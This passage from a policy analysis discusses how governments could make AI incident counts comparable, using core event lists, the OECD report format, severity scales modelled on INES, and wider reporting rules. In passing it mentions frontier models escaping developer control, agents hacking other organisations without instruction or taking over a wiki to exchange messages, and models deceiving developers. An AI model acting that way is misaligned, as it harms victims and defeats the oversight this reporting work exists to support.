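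Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries they studied had reporting systems beyond independent databases. The AI databases have little support from industry or government, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Official reports should improve on press coverage, because companies know about failures that never reach a newspaper. But European data protection authorities had a common definition, a common deadline and more than seven years of practice, and their notification rates still differed by a factor of 163. Gaps of that size could persist for years in AI incident counts even if governments agreed on a definition, except perhaps in counts of deaths that an AI system clearly caused.

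## Ways to make national counts comparable

European data breach counts still differed widely between countries under a shared definition, so governments that want comparable AI incident counts have to do more than align the wording of their laws. They could agree on a few events that they all count, collect the same facts about each incident, grade harm on one scale, or require reports of more events. These measures solve different problems, and some would make totals harder to compare.

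### A core set of events

Governments could keep their own reporting laws and also count a small set of events that they had agreed on. Nuclear regulators do something similar. In the United States, operators follow domestic reporting rules and do not have to rate events on the international severity scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has promised to rate events that meet agreed criteria and send the ratings to the IAEA.

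Only two kinds of AI event fall fairly clearly within the EU's, California's and China's rules:

- a frontier model escapes its developer's control, someone dies as a result, and 100,000 people lose an essential service
- an AI agent carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and destroys property worth more than $1 billion

A chemical attack planned with a model's help would not qualify, because China's measures require harm to a network or its data. No publicly known incident from 2026 would qualify either, so every country would have reported zero.

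A useful core therefore has to include more than this overlap. The table lists four events for a draft core and shows which cases each authority would have to add to those its AI or cybersecurity rules already cover.

| Core event | EU would add | California would add | China would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system's failure clearly causes a death within 30 days | Deaths reported under medical device and vehicle laws | Deaths without loss of control of a frontier model | Deaths, which its thresholds ignore |
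| An AI failure cuts off an essential service for 100,000 people | Outages that engineers can fully repair | Outages without injury | Nothing |
| A frontier model's weights leave the developer's control without permission | Thefts from companies that have not signed the Code | Thefts without injury | Thefts that do not clearly meet a threshold |
| An AI agent enters another organisation's non-public systems without instruction | Breaches during internal tests, if the Act exempts them | Breaches without injury | Breaches below its numerical thresholds |

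Each event would count once, in the victim's country, or in the developer's country if model weights were stolen. The Hugging Face breach would count as one American incident, and the Medicare breach would count as one Australian incident.

The last two events do not require harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue for such triggers when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the initial event and the damage. Stolen weights fit this description well. Gomez and colleagues also list a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The draft omits this trigger because governments would first have to agree on how much help counts.

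The draft also leaves out biased hiring tools, leaked chatbot records, non-fatal injuries, deepfakes and deception in a laboratory. A 30-day limit would exclude the death of a cancer patient a year after software misread her scan.

Officials would need staff to find AI cases among medical device, road accident and police records. California's legislature would also have to amend SB 53 before the state could require reports of thefts that injured nobody.

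A more basic problem is that a small core produces small counts. If one country averages two core events a year and another averages four, the more dangerous country will have the higher count in only about 73% of years. Governments could pool several years of data, but then a change in safety would take years to appear.

### A common report format

With a common format, researchers could apply any country's definition to the same reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's version in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible fields from the OECD's system for classifying AI, its product recall portal, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that supplied other important details. Seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

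| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Affected groups; effects on rights; relevant OECD principles |
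| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information |

Date and country are optional, so a valid report could lack the two facts that a national annual count needs most. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and any authority that publishes totals should start by requiring these two.

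The options in the severity field are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". Countries can set different thresholds for "serious", so the underlying facts, such as the number of deaths, are more useful than the label for recounting incidents.

*From deepfake scams to biased AI*, on the OECD's website, describes a wrongful arrest that illustrates how recoding works. Facial recognition software wrongly linked a man in Atlanta to a handbag theft in Louisiana, and he spent days in jail and lost thousands of dollars. An official could code the software as a "contributing factor", the harm as economic loss and a violation of rights, the task as recognition, and the number of people affected as one. The table applies each law's definition as if the arrest had happened in that law's jurisdiction.

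| Definition | Does it count? | Deciding fact | Where the fact appears in the OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Yes | Violation of rights | Type of harm, mandatory |
| EU AI Act, literal reading | Yes, if the software is high-risk | Breach of obligations that protect rights | Type of harm, mandatory; task, optional |
| EU, Commission's draft guidance | Probably not | One person affected, not a "large scale" | Amount of harm, optional |
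| California, SB 53 | No | No bodily injury and no frontier model | Amount of harm, optional; no field for training compute |
| China, 2025 measures | No | No harm to a network or its data | Description, mandatory |

The same page describes a deepfake scam that cost a woman €830,000. That is more than China's threshold of 5 million yuan, but the scam harmed no network or data. A researcher who filtered reports only by the size of the loss would wrongly count it as a cybersecurity incident under China's rules.

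For a full recount, the form would also need to record the computing power used to train the model, whether the event happened during a test, whether the model deceived its developer, how long an outage lasted, and whether engineers could reverse the damage. Companies rarely know all this in the first hours, so authorities could require it in the final report.

Recoding thousands of reports by hand would be slow. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database by type of risk, severity and the AI Act's risk categories. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Errors of this size matter when few incidents are severe. If 50 of 1,000 reports belonged above a threshold and the model wrongly moved up 2% of the other 950, it would add 19 false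 cases to the 50 real ones.

Since recoding can't add incidents that nobody reported, a common format would help most between countries whose laws already collect similar events.

### A common severity scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, while events without safety significance rank below the scale, at Level 0. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) has officials assess an event in three areas:

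1. the effect on people and the environment
2. the effect on radiological barriers and controls at a facility
3. the weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent an accident

The highest of the three results becomes the event's level. If safety layers failed but nothing else happened, the event can't go above Level 3. Factors such as a poor safety culture can raise the rating for weakened protection by one level, but not past Level 3. One death from radiation is Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is Level 5, and Chernobyl is Level 7. Officials can publish a provisional rating and correct it later. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at Level 5 a week after the 2011 earthquake and raised it to Level 7 in April.

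This method suits AI in one respect, because it can rate a dangerous failure that hurt nobody. Three Mile Island reached Level 5 because of damage to its reactor core, although little radiation escaped. An AI scale could similarly grade the Hugging Face breach by how far the agents got past OpenAI's controls. But INES excludes malicious acts, and an AI scale that did the same would leave out fraud, deepfakes and many cyberattacks.

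Several researchers have proposed severity scales for AI incidents. The scale in MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. A language model uses it to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database. Mylius, who built an earlier version of the tool, does not claim that a given level is equally bad for every type of harm. Unless it is, officials can't use an incident's highest rating as its overall severity, as they do for nuclear events.

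The top level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, and a "total surveillance state". National counts at this level would be hard to compare because two governments could agree on how to count deaths but disagree about whether a country had become a surveillance state.

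*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes six levels with much wider steps. It sets their upper limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting from 21, so the first four limits before rounding are 21, 714 (21 × 34), 39,270 and about 3.5 million. Officials would seldom disagree about a disaster's level, but if the limits are deaths, nearly every known AI incident would fall into the lowest level.

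Severity levels also cannot be meaningfully added or averaged. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, points out that severity labels rank incidents but do not show how much worse one level is than the next. A country with one incident at Level 1 and one at Level 5 has the same average as a country with two at Level 3, though the harm may be very different. Authorities should therefore publish the number of incidents at each level rather than an average.

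Gomez and colleagues found another weakness when they tested a five-level scale on real incidents. The scale understated the harm from the chatbot Grok, whose users created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. The episode reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. For harms with no clear beginning, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring how common the harm is and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to define the harm in the same way.

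The IAEA, which runs the INES severity scale for nuclear events, considers it unsuitable for comparing countries' safety. Countries publish minor events differently and find it hard to separate Level 0 from Level 1 consistently. Events at Level 2 and above are too few for a reliable comparison, and their number changes from year to year. AI regulators would face the same problems if they used a severity scale to rank countries, with a newer scale and more varied harms. They could still use the scale to compare individual incidents, such as two power cuts in different countries.

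### Wider reporting

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, is mainly about learning from failures, but its seven recommendations would also affect national counts.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on the count | Likely effect on comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Larger | Worse, unless authorities define them precisely and count them separately |
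| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Larger | Better if all countries do it |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Little change | Better, because outsiders check the company's classification |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Larger | Better, because officials can match reports from victims and developers |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Little change | Better, because officials can reclassify old cases |
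| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | Larger | Worse if only some countries offer them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Little change at first | Little change |

Requiring developers to report incidents in internal testing would settle the doubt about the EU's exemption and bring the EU's rules closer to California's. The rule would also have to specify who reports when a developer hires an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta describe a test by such a laboratory in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

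A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If companies in one country report 80% of detected incidents under a safe harbour and those in another report 40% without one, the first country's count will be twice as high for the same number of detected incidents. If both countries adopted safe harbours and reporting rose to between 80% and 95%, differences in reporting could make one country's count at most 19% higher than the other's for the same number of detected incidents. Safe harbours would therefore make counts less comparable while only some countries had them, and more comparable once they were common.

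The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the industry's case for narrower rules in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that important warnings are hard to spot. It adds that companies interpret vague definitions differently, "undermining comparability", and that voluntary channels are usually better for near misses.

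Near misses can be defined precisely, though the forum is right about vague definitions. For example, "An agent entered another organisation's non-public systems" is easier to apply than California's "materially increased catastrophic risk". The forum's members have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025, which may well prevent incidents but doesn't give the public a count. Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most early warning signs and have the least incentive to report them, which is a good reason to require reporting of at least some near misses.

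More reporting channels would help authorities learn about incidents that developers don't see. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the American aviation regulator, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. An AI authority could open separate channels for hospital staff, employers and security researchers.

### Whether to harmonise now

The existing definitions serve different domestic purposes, so a single legal definition would suit some countries badly. A core count avoids this problem because it leaves the national laws in place. INES similarly does not determine which events operators must report to their regulators.

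A shared minimum could also become the maximum. Companies could ask why they must report a biased credit score in Europe when the international core omits it. New York gave up a broader definition of a critical safety incident for California's, which is some evidence for this worry. Governments could reduce the risk by putting the core in an agreement about statistics, stating that it doesn't limit national law, and publishing the domestic total beside the core count. Lobbyists could still cite the core to argue against broader rules.

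The technology may also change faster than an agreement can. A definition written in 2023 would probably not have mentioned agents that take over a wiki to exchange messages. But INES began in 1990 with nuclear power plants, and its sponsors later extended it to transport and to radiation sources in hospitals and industry. AI authorities could also revise the core every few years. If they published counts under both the old and new definitions for the first year after a revision, readers could see how much of the change in the count came from the definition.

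Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting before they build separate systems, because changing those systems later would be expensive and inefficient. It is too late for the EU, California and China to do this, but not for most countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, starting with common categories. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that expert talks with Finland and Norway would follow, without a timetable. A few countries could use such a pilot to test a core set before it goes into a treaty.

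The arguments for delaying a single law are much stronger than those for delaying shared facts and a small common count. Governments can start with the latter two without changing their definitions.

### What a state could publish today

A state does not need an international agreement to explain its own total. With each annual count, it could publish:

- the definition and guidance in force, with the date of any change
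- the number of companies that had to report, and the number of models or systems covered
- how many incidents came to light through companies' own monitoring, users, researchers, journalists or other authorities
- the number of initial reports, confirmed incidents and withdrawn reports, and the rule for combining similar incidents
- confirmed incidents by type and amount of harm, with near misses in a separate column
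- known AI incidents that companies reported under other laws, such as those on medical devices

Knowing how many companies a rule covers would by itself change how people read its total. Zero incidents among five developers is weak evidence of safety. If the rule covered 5,000 companies, a count of zero would more likely suggest that the threshold was very high or that companies were not reporting. Knowing how incidents were detected would help readers judge whether a rise came from better detection or from more dangerous AI.

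Cal OES could combine several years in any detailed breakdown to keep the few covered developers anonymous. Either way, it could publish the definition and the number of covered companies, because neither identifies who reported an incident.
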